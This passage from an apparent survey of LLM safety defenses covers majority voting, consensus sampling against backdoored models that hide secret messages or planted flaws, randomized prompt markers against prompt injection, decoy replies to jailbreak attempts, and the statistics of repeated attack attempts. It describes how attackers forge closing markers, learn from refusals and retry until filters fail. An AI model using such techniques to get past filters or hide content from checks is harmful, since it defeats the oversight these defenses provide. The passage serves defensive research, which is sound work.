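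Attackers who knew how RAGSentinel works but couldn't query its encoder raised the attack success rate on HotpotQA only from about 8% to 11%. Quan and colleagues leave open what an attacker with access to the encoder could do. The number of poisoned documents mattered more. With two poisoned documents among ten, the attack success rate stayed below 14%, but with four or more, attacks succeeded more often than the system answered correctly.

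All these defenses assume a limit on the number of poisoned documents, but a single attacker can publish many pages. The assumption is most plausible for an open web search on a popular subject, where established sites fill most of the top ten results. It is less plausible for an obscure question that few legitimate pages discuss, or for a company database to which many people can add files.

### Sampling only what several models would write

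Voting across separate documents does not protect against a jailbreak that the user types, because every run sends the same request to the same model. Defending against this attack requires separate models.

Votes among chat models are hard to count because no two answers are worded alike. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, avoid this problem by using probabilities. A language model can compute the probability that it would have written any given text by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens. The system can therefore compute how likely each model would have been to write another model's answer.

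Their main concern is that a model could hide something harmful in its output, such as a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture or a security flaw in a long program, in ways that are provably undetectable from the output alone. But the model that planted the message gives that exact output a far higher probability than an honest model would.

The defender has $k$ models and believes that at least $s$ of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm goes as follows:

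1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and have it write an answer $y$.
2. Compute the probability that each of the $k$ models gives to $y$, and sort these from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)}(y) \le \dots \le p_{(k)}(y)$.
3. Accept $y$ with probability

$$\frac{\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_{(i)}(y)}$$

4. If the answer is rejected, start again. After $R$ rejections, abstain.

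The fraction is the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities divided by the average of all of them. Suppose there are three models and two are assumed safe, so $s = 2$. One model writes an answer and assigns it a probability of 0.5, while the other two assign it 0.001 each. The two smallest average 0.001 and all three average about 0.167, so the system accepts the answer about 0.6% of the time. If the probabilities are instead 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, the averages are 0.225 and 0.25, and the system accepts the answer 90% of the time.

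The safety guarantee holds because two terms cancel. The system picks a model at random, so the chance of drawing $y$ in a given round is the average of all $k$ probabilities, which is also the denominator of the fraction. Multiplying this chance by the fraction leaves the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities. The system therefore has a 0.1% chance of returning the suspicious answer in any round, the same as under the two models that gave it the lowest probabilities, no matter how likely the third model was to produce it.

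Over $R$ rounds the risk can grow at most $R$ times. Take any set $U$ of unsafe answers, and let $r_1, \dots, r_s$ be the $s$ smallest of the models' own probabilities of producing an answer in $U$. Then

$$\Pr[\text{the system returns an answer in } U] \le R \times \frac{r_1 + \dots + r_s}{s}$$ In words, the system is at most $R$ times as risky as the average of its $s$ safest models. The theorem holds for every set $U$ at once, so nobody has to define what counts as unsafe.

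The protection this gives depends on how safe the safest models are. If two of the three would each produce a hidden flaw once in a million answers, the risk over ten rounds is at most one in 100,000, even if the third model plants a flaw every time. If a jailbreak works on 30% of draws from each of the two safest models, the upper bound on the risk is 30% for a single round and exceeds 100% for four rounds, so it no longer limits the risk.

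Kalai and colleagues expect the method to do more against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone trains into a model, than against jailbreaks. If the method uses three models and assumes two are safe, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in at least two. An attacker doesn't have to plant a jailbreak, and some jailbreaks work on many models.

### The price of agreement

The system returns an answer only if the models could plausibly have written the same text. Kalai and colleagues measure this by overlap, which for two models is the sum, over all possible answers, of the smaller of the probabilities the two models give that answer. Identical models have an overlap of 1, and models with no possible answers in common have an overlap of 0.

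In a group of three where the two safe models have an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining after $R$ rounds is at most $0.9^R$. This limit is 35% after 10 rounds, 12% after 20 and about 1% after 44. The risk bound rises from 10 times the safe models' risk after 10 rounds to 44 times after 44.

An overlap of 0.2 is realistic for a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula, but the overlap for a page of prose may be vanishingly small. Two good models can agree on every fact and still choose different words, and earlier experiments found little overlap even between models trained in the same way. With so little overlap, the system would abstain on almost every long answer. It also needs every model's output probabilities. A defender who runs open models has these, but a commercial provider may not supply them.

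Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images, which the model Janus-Pro-7B also generates token by token. Two of their three sources were ordinary, and the third hid a fictitious credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number one time in three. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 trials. It abstained in 37% of trials with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and 0% with four.

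Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the setup was favorable by calling it a sanity check. Both ordinary sources were the same model, so their overlap was perfect. Even so, the formula predicts that the system abstains half the time after one round, because the hostile source gave ordinary pictures a probability of zero, which halved the average of the two smallest probabilities. A hostile model can therefore cause abstentions by assigning low probabilities to good answers.

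*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) tries to solve this problem with a variant called Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. It runs the same $R$ rounds but records the rejected answers. If every round fails, it takes the $s$ rejected answers with the highest acceptance probabilities, adds up the $k-s$ largest model probabilities for each, and returns the answer with the highest sum.

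This adds a term to the risk, equal to the chance that all $R$ rounds fail multiplied by the chance that the fallback picks something unsafe. The paper treats the term as negligible because the first factor shrinks as $R$ grows. But that factor shrinks slowly when the models overlap little, which is when the original method abstains and the fallback takes over.

The fallback's final step can also favor the wrong answer. Suppose the rejected answers are the two from the example above, with three models, two of which are assumed safe. Both answers make the shortlist, and each one's sum is just its largest probability. The fallback would return the suspicious answer, because its sum is 0.5 and the other answer's is 0.3.

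The paper's simulations used distributions based on real models' outputs, with altered versions to represent hostile models. An answer counted as safe if it came from a safe model, whatever its content. When unsafe models were in the minority, the original method returned a safe model's answer 20% of the time and abstained 72% of the time, which leaves about 8% for answers from unsafe models. Reliable Consensus Sampling returned a safe model's answer 83% of the time and an unsafe model's 17%.

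The share of good answers quadrupled, while the share from unsafe models doubled. Among the answers users received, the proportion from safe models rose from about 72% to 83%. That is an improvement for a service that has to answer every request. The original method is better if an unsafe answer does serious harm and an abstention does little.

### Do different models fail on the same inputs?

The consensus theorem requires $s$ of the models to be safe on the prompt in question. It doesn't require them to fail independently, but shared weaknesses make it less likely that $s$ of them will be safe. Shared weaknesses affect an ordinary vote more directly, because it corrects an error only when most of the models don't make it.

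Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. On results collected by Hugging Face, where random choice would produce agreement 12.7% of the time, every pair of models agreed more often than chance. On a second collection, HELM, 97.5% of pairs agreed more often than chance. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer, the same underlying architecture or a similar size. It was also higher between more accurate models, so a defender who picks the best models may be picking those most likely to agree when they are wrong.

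Some of this agreement reflects mistakes in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined more than 12,000 exam questions and found 160 that all 37 models got wrong. On one of them, all 37 gave the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 did. If the models had chosen at random among the wrong answers, only about 23% would have picked the most popular one. But some of these questions were flawed, and the models had good reason to agree.

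*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a benchmark published in October 2026, shows how shared errors weaken voting. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model answered correctly on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right only 75% of the time but erred independently, a majority would be right about 98% of the time.

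Attacks also carry over between models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) traces this to similarities in how models represent their inputs. In Quan and colleagues' tests of undefended systems on HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG succeeded 60% of the time against Mistral, 51% against Llama 3.1 and 61% against Qwen 2.5, though it needs no access to the model that will read its poisoned documents. Even if the models' failures had been independent, a majority of the three would have given the attacker's answer to about 61% of the questions.

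Models differ in how well they resist jailbreaks written in ordinary language. Of the six models Pratap and colleagues tested, four refused all 100 jailbreaks, so a majority vote among the six would have blocked every one. Any of those four would have done the same alone, with one model to run instead of six. Voting is more useful when every model has weaknesses but they differ from model to model.

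A determined attacker can also look for what the members of a group have in common. He, Wei and colleagues showed this for image classifiers in their 2017 paper, *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong*. They combined several defenses that attackers could already beat individually, and found that an attacker who took the whole combination into account could still fool it with small changes to the image. Feature squeezing, the forerunner of JailGuard, was among the defenses they beat.

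### What correlation does to a vote

A simple model shows how much shared weaknesses cost. Suppose each language model in a group fails on 10% of attacks. On a share $\rho$ of attacks, all the models behave identically, and on the rest they fail independently. This makes $\rho$ the correlation between any two models' failures. A majority of $n$ models then fails with probability

$$\rho\,p + (1-\rho)\sum_{j > n/2} \binom{n}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

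with $p = 0.1$.

| Correlation between models | Majority of 5 fails | Majority of 51 fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | almost never |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| 0.25 | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| 0.75 | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Without correlation, five models cut the failure rate by a factor of almost 12. With a correlation of 0.25 the factor is about three, and with 0.5 it is less than two. At these correlations, adding more models barely helps, because the failure rate cannot fall below $\rho p$. A stricter rule, such as complying only when all five models agree to, doesn't remove this floor either, because attacks that work on every model would still get through.

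The correlation depends on the attacks people send as well as on the models. If an attacker tries prompts on several open models and keeps only the ones that work on all of them, the correlation will be much closer to 1 than it would be for a random collection of attacks.

Models that different groups have trained in different ways are less likely to share a flaw, but they are also less likely to word a good answer alike, which makes consensus sampling harder. Kalai and colleagues suggest steering all the models toward a common style of answer. In one version, several large models each give short hints to a small model that is too weak to hide anything, and the small model writes the reply. Kalai and colleagues leave training such groups of models to future work.

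## The case for unpredictability: randomized prompts, models and refusals

Unlike voting defenses, a draw-once defense that picks a prompt template, filter or model at random depends on secrecy. The random choice helps only if the attacker has to commit to an attack before learning the result. An attack built for one template, filter or model may then be run against a different one.

### Two filters and a secret draw

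Suppose a service has two filters. Filter 1 misses attack A and catches attack B, while filter 2 does the reverse. If the service always uses the same filter and the attacker knows which one, the attacker can send the attack it misses and always get through. If the service instead picks one of the two at random, with equal probability, for each request, either attack gets through only half the time.

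The attacker can know everything about this defense except which filter the service will randomly select. If the service uses filter 1 with probability $q$ and filter 2 otherwise, attack A, which beats only filter 1, succeeds with probability $q$, and attack B, which beats only filter 2, succeeds with probability $1-q$. The attacker picks the attack more likely to succeed, so the defender's best choice is $q = \tfrac{1}{2}$.

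This is a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) uses the game to measure the benefit of randomness. Its "matching penny gap" is the share of classifiers that an attacker can fool one at a time, minus the largest share that a single input can fool. Here the gap is 100% minus 50%, or 50 percentage points. If some attack C got past both filters, the gap would be zero and the coin toss would not help.

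The service could also run both filters and block any request that either one flags. This stops A and B every time but produces more false alarms. The table assumes that each filter wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests, independently of the other.

| Policy | Attacker's best success rate | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Always filter 1, or always filter 2 | 100% | 2% |
| Secret coin toss | 50% | 2% |
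| Block if either objects | 0% | 4% |

Which policy is better depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, then in every 2,000 requests the coin toss lets through one attack, and the stricter rule blocks about 39 more harmless requests than the coin toss does. The stricter rule is therefore better if a successful attack does more than about 40 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. The coin toss has the advantage of running only one filter per request.

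### A proof in favor of randomness

In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of the argument that applies to classifiers. Under their assumptions, for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of two classifiers does better against the worst attack.

The proof starts with the original classifier and the best attack on it. It then adds a second classifier, chosen to do as well as possible against that attack, which handles a minority of inputs. Attacks on one classifier tend to fail on the other. The second classifier has its own weaknesses, but each attack now works only part of the time, and average performance under attack improves if the odds of using each classifier are set correctly.

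The theorem covers two labels and an attacker who doesn't randomize. It also assumes the attacker is penalized for altering inputs, based either on how many they alter or on how far they move them. Without the penalty, an attacker might alter every input even where this gained nothing, and the defender might have no better response than the original classifier. The theorem doesn't quantify the improvement.

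Pinot and colleagues then built such a mixture for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained the main classifier on attacked images, a method called adversarial training, and used it 80% of the time. They trained the second on images that fooled the first. Under a standard attack adapted to the mixture, accuracy was 55%, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. On unaltered images, the mixture was slightly less accurate, at 80% compared with 83%.

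### Why the measured gain disappeared

The result depended on a weak attack. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) found that the standard attack looks for a change to the image that raises the two classifiers' average error, measured on a smooth scale. If fooling each classifier requires moving the image in a different direction, the attack may move it in a direction between the two and fool neither.

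Their own attack goes through the classifiers one at a time, searching for a change that would fool each one and keeping it only if the mixture's overall accuracy doesn't rise. They trained mixtures using Pinot and colleagues' method and tested both attacks on them. With one common network design, the mixture's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.1% under the standard attack and 40.7% under the new one. The main classifier alone scored 45.7%, so randomizing had made the system less robust. The same happened with all five network designs they tried.

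In a second paper, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) worked out exactly when mixing two classifiers helps. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can fool each classifier. Let $P$ be the share on which the attacker can fool either one but needs a different alteration for each. Mixing helps only if $P$ is larger than the difference between $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$. The best odds are then 50-50, and the attacker's success rate is

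$$\frac{\eta_1 + \eta_2 - P}{2}$$

Otherwise, the defender should always use the better classifier. In the two-filter game all three quantities equal 1, which gives the familiar one half.

According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, an attacker can fool the second classifier in Pinot and colleagues' mixture on every image, so $\eta_2$ is 1. $P$ can't exceed $\eta_1$, because $P$ includes only images on which the attacker can fool both classifiers. The formula therefore can't fall below one half. If the main classifier's accuracy under attack is above 50%, the defender should use it alone. If it is below 50%, mixing can't raise accuracy past 50%. Pinot and colleagues' main classifier scored 42%, so the 55% they reported for the mixture can't be right.

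Dbouk and Shanbhag also found a limit for larger groups. Suppose the classifiers are ordered from most to least robust, and $\eta_k$ is the attacker's success rate against the $k$-th one. Choosing among them at random cannot lower the attacker's overall success rate below the smallest value of $\eta_k/k$. Ten classifiers that each fail on 60% of inputs could in principle lower that rate to 6%. Real mixtures do much worse, because an alteration that fools one classifier often fools the others.

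The same paper describes a better way to train a mixture. With four networks of one design, accuracy under the paper's stronger attack rose from 48.7% for a single network to 52.1% for the random mixture. A deterministic ensemble of four networks, which combines all their outputs for every image, scored 52.2%. The random mixture was no more robust than the ensemble, but it needed only a quarter of the computation.

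Random routing, in which a service picks one of several chat models for each request, makes sense only among models that are about equally robust and fail on different prompts. In Pratap and colleagues' tests, four of the six models refused everything, so using any one of those four would have stopped every jailbreak. Choosing randomly among all six would have let jailbreaks through 13.3% of the time on average.

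### Replacing the random choice with a fixed vote

The two-filter game has a deterministic solution that beats the coin toss, at least against attacks. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that for any random classifier with only two labels, there is a deterministic one that is at least as robust.

This follows from an averaging argument. Suppose an attacker finds the version of an attack that a random filter blocks least often, and the filter blocks that version 30% of the time. It then gets through 70% of the time. Suppose a fixed rule instead blocks any text that the random filter would block more often than some threshold. The attack gets past every threshold from 30% up, which is 70% of the possible thresholds. The same holds for false alarms on harmless texts. The random filter's error rate is therefore the average of the fixed rules' error rates, so at least one fixed rule must be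 at least as good as the random filter.

The fixed rule is a weighted vote when the randomized classifier chooses among several classifiers, and it is close to randomized smoothing when the classifier adds noise to its input. This does not contradict Pinot and colleagues, who penalize the attacker for altering inputs, whereas Gnecco Heredia and colleagues do not. The result also applies only if the defender can use the vote, so a service that can run only one model per request may still gain from choosing that model at random.

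With three or more labels, a randomized classifier can do better than any vote. Suppose three messages belong in three different categories, and an attacker can turn any two of them into the same text. There are three shared texts, one for each pair. A deterministic classifier has to give each shared text one label, and a message is safe only if both of its shared texts get its label. At most one of the three messages can be safe, so the attacker succeeds on at least two thirds of them. A classifier that picks at random between the two plausible labels fails on each message only half the time. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) constructed several cases in which randomizing significantly reduces the best achievable error, and identified three conditions that the data must meet for this to happen.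 A safety filter that only blocks or allows has two labels, so it doesn't get this benefit.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) gives a practical method for removing randomness. The defender draws several sets of random settings in advance, keeps them permanently, and takes a majority vote over the resulting classifiers. The number of classifiers the proof requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of alterations available to the attacker.

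The guarantee applies to inputs on which the random classifier is wrong clearly less than half the time, even under the worst alteration. It therefore doesn't help in the two-filter game, where the error rate is exactly one half. It can also require a lot of computation. For an attacker with 10<sup>72</sup> possible variants of a message, the formula gives about a million copies, though its constants are loose and far fewer might be enough.

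In practice, a vote over a few fixed networks worked about as well as fresh randomness for images. Ahmadi and colleagues started from a defense that puts random filters into a neural network and draws new ones for every image. They instead trained 11 networks, each with its own fixed random filters, and took a majority vote. Under one attack on CIFAR-10, this vote was 63.0% accurate, compared with 62.5% for a vote over 30 fresh draws in the original system. The comparison somewhat favors the 11 networks, because each could adjust to its filters during training. Both systems also did better against AutoAttack, which is normally the harder test, so the attacks may not have been at full strength.

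### Changing the structure of the prompt

Polymorphic prompts use a secret random draw to defend against prompt injection. An application usually puts a user's text or a retrieved document between markers, such as brackets, and tells the model to ignore any instructions inside them. An attacker who knows the markers can include a fake closing marker, so that the model treats the text after it as the developer's.

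Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, choose a new pair of markers at random for every request. The system can also vary the template, which tells the model where the untrusted text begins and ends. If there are $n$ pairs and the attacker knows the whole list, a guess is right with probability $1/n$. A wrong guess may still work, because the model sometimes follows instructions inside the markers. Let $\bar{p}$ be the average chance of that. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues assume that a correct guess always works, so the attack succeeds with probability

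$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar{p}$$

With 100 pairs and $\bar{p} = 5\%$, this is 5.95%. With 1,000 pairs and $\bar{p} = 1\%$, it is 1.1%. A longer list reduces only the part that depends on guessing. Even with unlimited markers, attacks would succeed at the rate $\bar{p}$, which depends on how well the model respects the boundary.

The team therefore put much of its effort into finding good markers. They began with 100 pairs, tested them against variants of their 20 strongest attacks, and kept 20. A language model then produced variations on these, and repeated rounds of testing left 84 pairs that each failed no more than 10% of the time. Long markers made of ordinary keyboard symbols and explicit labels such as "BEGIN" worked best. Emoji markers never got below a 10% failure rate.

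The wording of the template mattered even more. In a test of five templates on GPT-3.5, with around 300 attacks per template, the attack success rate ranged from 21% for the best template to 95% for the worst.

The final test used 1,200 attacks of 12 known kinds, with five attempts each, against an agent that summarizes text. The attack success rate was 1.8% on GPT-3.5, 1.9% on GPT-4, 4.3% on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% on Llama 3.3 70B. Role-play attacks still worked on Llama a third of the time. Choosing the markers took 0.06 milliseconds per request, and the team saw no loss of quality on harmless prompts.

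These low rates don't show how much the randomness contributed. The attacks came from earlier work, whose writers couldn't have known the new markers, so one fixed, well-chosen pair might have stopped most of them. Randomizing should matter more against an attacker who probes the application to learn its markers, but Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work.

### Refusals that tell the attacker less

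A defender can also randomize refusals, either by making it uncertain whether the system will refuse or by hiding what a refusal means.

Random refusals are a poor tradeoff if they apply to every request. If a service randomly refuses 20% of all requests, a jailbreak that used to work half the time still works 40% of the time, and one in five harmless requests is refused. It makes more sense to randomize only near a filter's threshold, so that a request with a borderline risk score sometimes passes. An attacker can learn which side of a fixed threshold a prompt is on from a single query, but if the threshold is random, estimating the prompt's refusal rate to within ten percentage points can take about 100 queries. The drawback is that every borderline prompt has some chance of getting through.

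Hiding what a refusal means is meant to counter attacks that use failed attempts to improve later ones, such as PAIR. The more accurate a filter's refusals are, the more reliably they guide the attacker's search. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 100 PAIR attacks on a system with an input filter. The first two columns are the paper's figures. The third, calculated from them, is the share of the remaining attacks that succeeded at each step.

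| Step | Attacks successful so far | Success among those remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 26% | 16% |
| 3 | 36% | 14% |
| 4 | 80% | 69% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

The filter stopped 88% of the attacks at the first step, but all of them had succeeded by the fifth. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the early refusals guided the attacker to prompts that worked. However, they label the data as covering "Successful PAIR Attacks". If they included only attacks that eventually succeeded, the final 100% success rate was guaranteed.

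The table also doesn't include an attacker who gets no useful feedback. Retrying with a constant 12% chance of success at each step would have broken 47% of the targets by step five. Success rates in the first three steps were close to 12%, so any learning shows up only in the jump at step four, and selection could also have contributed to that jump.

Zhao and colleagues' defense, ProAct, replaces refusals with decoys. One model checks whether the chatbot has refused a request. If it has, another model receives a short summary of the topic and writes a harmless reply that looks like compliance, such as a meaningless string of code that supposedly contains the instructions. A third model judges whether the reply looks harmful, and the system revises it until it does or the attempts run out. The attacker's program counts the decoy as a success and stops searching.

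The tests used four automated attacks on six models. On HarmBench, ProAct cut PAIR's ASR from 57% to 3% on Qwen2.5 7B. It also cut the ASR of X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over a whole conversation, from 77% to 13% on GPT-4.1-mini and from 54% to 29% on GPT-5-mini. The weakest result was on JailbreakBench, where X-Teaming's ASR on Llama 3 8B fell only from 79% to 69%. ProAct works only on requests that the chatbot refuses or another filter catches. When an output filter also triggered the decoys, X-Teaming's ASR on GPT-4.1-mini was 2% or less on all four sets of prompts.

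On one of those sets, an average of 69% of the successful defenses came from an attacker's program accepting a decoy and stopping early, so the results depend on how readily the attacker's judge accepts decoys. By default, GPT-4.1-mini was both the attacker's judge and the model that ProAct used to check its decoys, which favors the defense. Still, GPT-5 gave the decoys an average of 4.5 out of 5 for compliance, so a stronger judge may not be enough to detect them, although a person who tried to decode the text would find nothing in it.

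### Costs to honest users

Random decisions treat people arbitrarily. Two people can ask the same borderline question and get different answers for no reason that either could discover. Language models are already inconsistent in this way to some extent, but a service that randomizes refusals deliberately makes them more so. This is more unfair when the decision matters more, such as when a filter blocks an account rather than a single message.

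Randomization also makes appeals harder. When a user reports a wrongful refusal, the request may work when a support worker tries it, and nobody can tell whether the service has fixed a fault or the random draw has come out differently. A service can avoid this by recording each random choice so that staff can reproduce the decision. Ahmadi and colleagues cite consistent treatment of the same input as one reason to replace random classifiers with fixed ones.

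Decoys have a more serious drawback. ProAct reacts to refusals, and models sometimes refuse harmless requests. Someone who asks how to kill a Python process and gets a refusal knows to rephrase the question or look elsewhere. If they instead get a string of code and an assurance that it contains the answer, they may waste time trying to decode it because they don't know the model refused. A convincing false answer to a medical or safety question could do real harm. ProAct instructs the model that writes the decoys to avoid words such as "non-functional" that might give them away.

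Zhao and colleagues report that ProAct doesn't reduce usefulness, based on a test in which two models followed instructions exactly as well with it as without it. But the test used ordinary tasks with constraints on length and format, which models have little reason to refuse, so it provides almost no evidence about how ProAct affects people whose harmless requests sound dangerous. A fairer test would use a set like XSTest and count how many harmless requests received a decoy.

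Decoys can also mislead people who test models for safety. Outside researchers often use automated judges much like the attacker's, and those judges would record decoys as harmful answers. The service could let approved testers turn the decoys off, but independent researchers without that option would overestimate how often the model gives dangerous help.

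## Repeated attempts: does randomness protect, or only delay?

When a service picks one of two filters by a secret coin toss for each message, an attack that beats only one of them fails half the time. But an attacker who sends it five times has a 97% chance of getting through at least once. Skeptics conclude that randomness only delays a persistent attacker. Defenders reply that a delay is valuable when attempts are limited or risky.

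### The case against randomness

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argued in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that randomness weakens a defense against anyone willing to retry. They named the effect the Nag Factor, after research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in. Their attacker needs no skill, because he only has to submit the same input repeatedly and see the verdict.

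Suppose a random filter blocks each attack on 90% of attempts, independently each time. The chance that it blocks the same attack ten times in a row is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. Now suppose the defender makes the random choices once and keeps them, so that the same message always gets the same result. This fixed filter also blocks 90% of attacks on average, but resending a blocked attack never gets it through, so the filter still stops 90% of attacks after ten attempts at each.

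Lucas and colleagues tested how well randomized smoothing withstands repeated attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs. A classifier labeled 100,000 noisy copies of each test image. The researchers shuffled the labels into groups, treated the most common label in each group as one verdict, and calculated how often an attacker would get at least one wrong verdict in a given number of tries. They compared this with a fixed version that used the same noise for every prediction. The random version was less robust at every group size tested, including 100 copies. Larger groups give steadier verdicts, but an image with a nearly tied vote will still produce an error eventually.

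Fixing the random choices might make a defense easier to beat for an attacker who knows everything about it, so the team also ran a standard optimization-based attack on fixed and random versions of three image defenses. With smoothing, the two versions were equally robust once the vote included about five copies. The two versions also did about equally well for a defense that adds noise and then shifts the image toward what is typical according to a trained model.

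The third defense, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, a type of model used to generate images. The random version was 88% accurate under attack, compared with 67% for a version with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and three patterns matched the random version. Lucas and colleagues concluded that most of the protection comes from removing the noise, but using a single fixed pattern still lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points. An attacker who keeps trying also gets three chances instead of one when a service rotates through three patterns.

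Randomness also makes a defense harder to test. One failed run is enough to show that an input doesn't beat a fixed defense, but the same input may beat a random defense on another run. To show with 95% confidence that an attack works less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 failures in a row. When an attack improves an input step by step, it is also hard to tell whether a change helped or the result was luck, so a weak test can make a random defense look strong. Testers can systematically try slightly altered versions of an input against a fixed defense, and Lucas and colleagues propose a method for doing so. They advise designers to avoid randomness where possible in defenses meant to withstand an attacker who knows how the defense works.

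This advice is harder to follow with language models because hosted models vary even at temperature zero. A provider can fix the random choices in a filter more easily than it can make a chat model repeatable. A fixed system also gives the same verdict only for exactly the same input, so an attacker who changes a word or adds a space may get a different verdict.

The argument also assumes that queries are cheap and safe for the attacker and that a success is valuable. Defenders mostly dispute these assumptions rather than the mathematics.

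### How success adds up

If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. The chance that $N$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

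If each attempt has a small probability $p$ of success, an attacker needs about $0.69/p$ attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once, or 69 at 1% and about 690 at 0.1%. A defense that cuts $p$ by a factor of ten therefore makes the attacker try about ten times as often. Unless it cuts $p$ to zero, an attacker with unlimited attempts eventually succeeds. Research has found that attack success rates climb with repeated sampling, even for models that resist most single attempts.

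The formula applies to a single target, such as one harmful request. A benchmark contains many targets with different values of $p$, and its ASR@N is the average of $1-(1-p_i)^N$ over all of them. This average rises more slowly than it would if every target had the average $p$.

If every request in a benchmark succeeds on 5% of attempts, nearly all of them will succeed at least once in 100 attempts each. If 5% of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, extra attempts gain the attacker nothing. On real benchmarks, the easy requests succeed first, and the ones that remain are harder than average.

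### Predicting many attempts from a few

Predicting the result from a smaller test would avoid making 1,000 attempts on every target. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* by modeling how $p$ varies between targets. They assume that $p$ follows a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The average success rate is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. When $\alpha$ is small, many targets have a success rate close to zero.

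Averaging the formula over this distribution gives

$$\text{ASR@}N = 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The approximation shows that the share of unbroken targets shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.4$, ten times as many attempts leave about 40% of the unbroken targets still standing. With $\alpha = 1$, they leave only 10%.

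The next table compares two invented benchmarks with the same average success rate, 9.1%. In the first, every target has that rate. In the second, the rates follow a beta distribution with $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$, values that Feng and colleagues used in a simulation.

| Attempts per target | Broken if all targets are alike | Broken if targets vary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
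| 100 | over 99.9% | 74% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 89% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 96% |

To estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the researchers make $n$ attempts on each target and count the successes. They then find the two values that make those counts most likely. This works better than treating each target's observed rate as its true rate, because a target with no successes in 100 attempts might still have a $p$ of 0.5%. Their preferred prediction starts from the measured result at $n$ attempts:

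$$1-\text{ASR@}N \approx (1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If 100 attempts break 60% of targets, 40% remain unbroken. With $\alpha = 0.4$, 1,000 attempts would leave about 16% unbroken, for a predicted attack success rate of 84%.

Feng and colleagues predicted ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per target with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth.

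The fitted values describe one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, so changing any of these requires a new fit. Predictions are also less certain far beyond the measured range. A beta distribution gives every target some chance of breaking, so the predicted ASR always approaches 100% as attempts increase. Some targets may never break, and 100 failures are not enough to distinguish a $p$ of zero from a $p$ of one in 10,000.

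The judge's errors add up in the same way. If a judge wrongly labels one harmless response in 1,000 as harmful, then after 1,000 attempts per target it will have reported 63% of unbreakable targets as broken. A large $N$ therefore requires a very accurate judge, or a person to check the reported successes.

### What the published curves show

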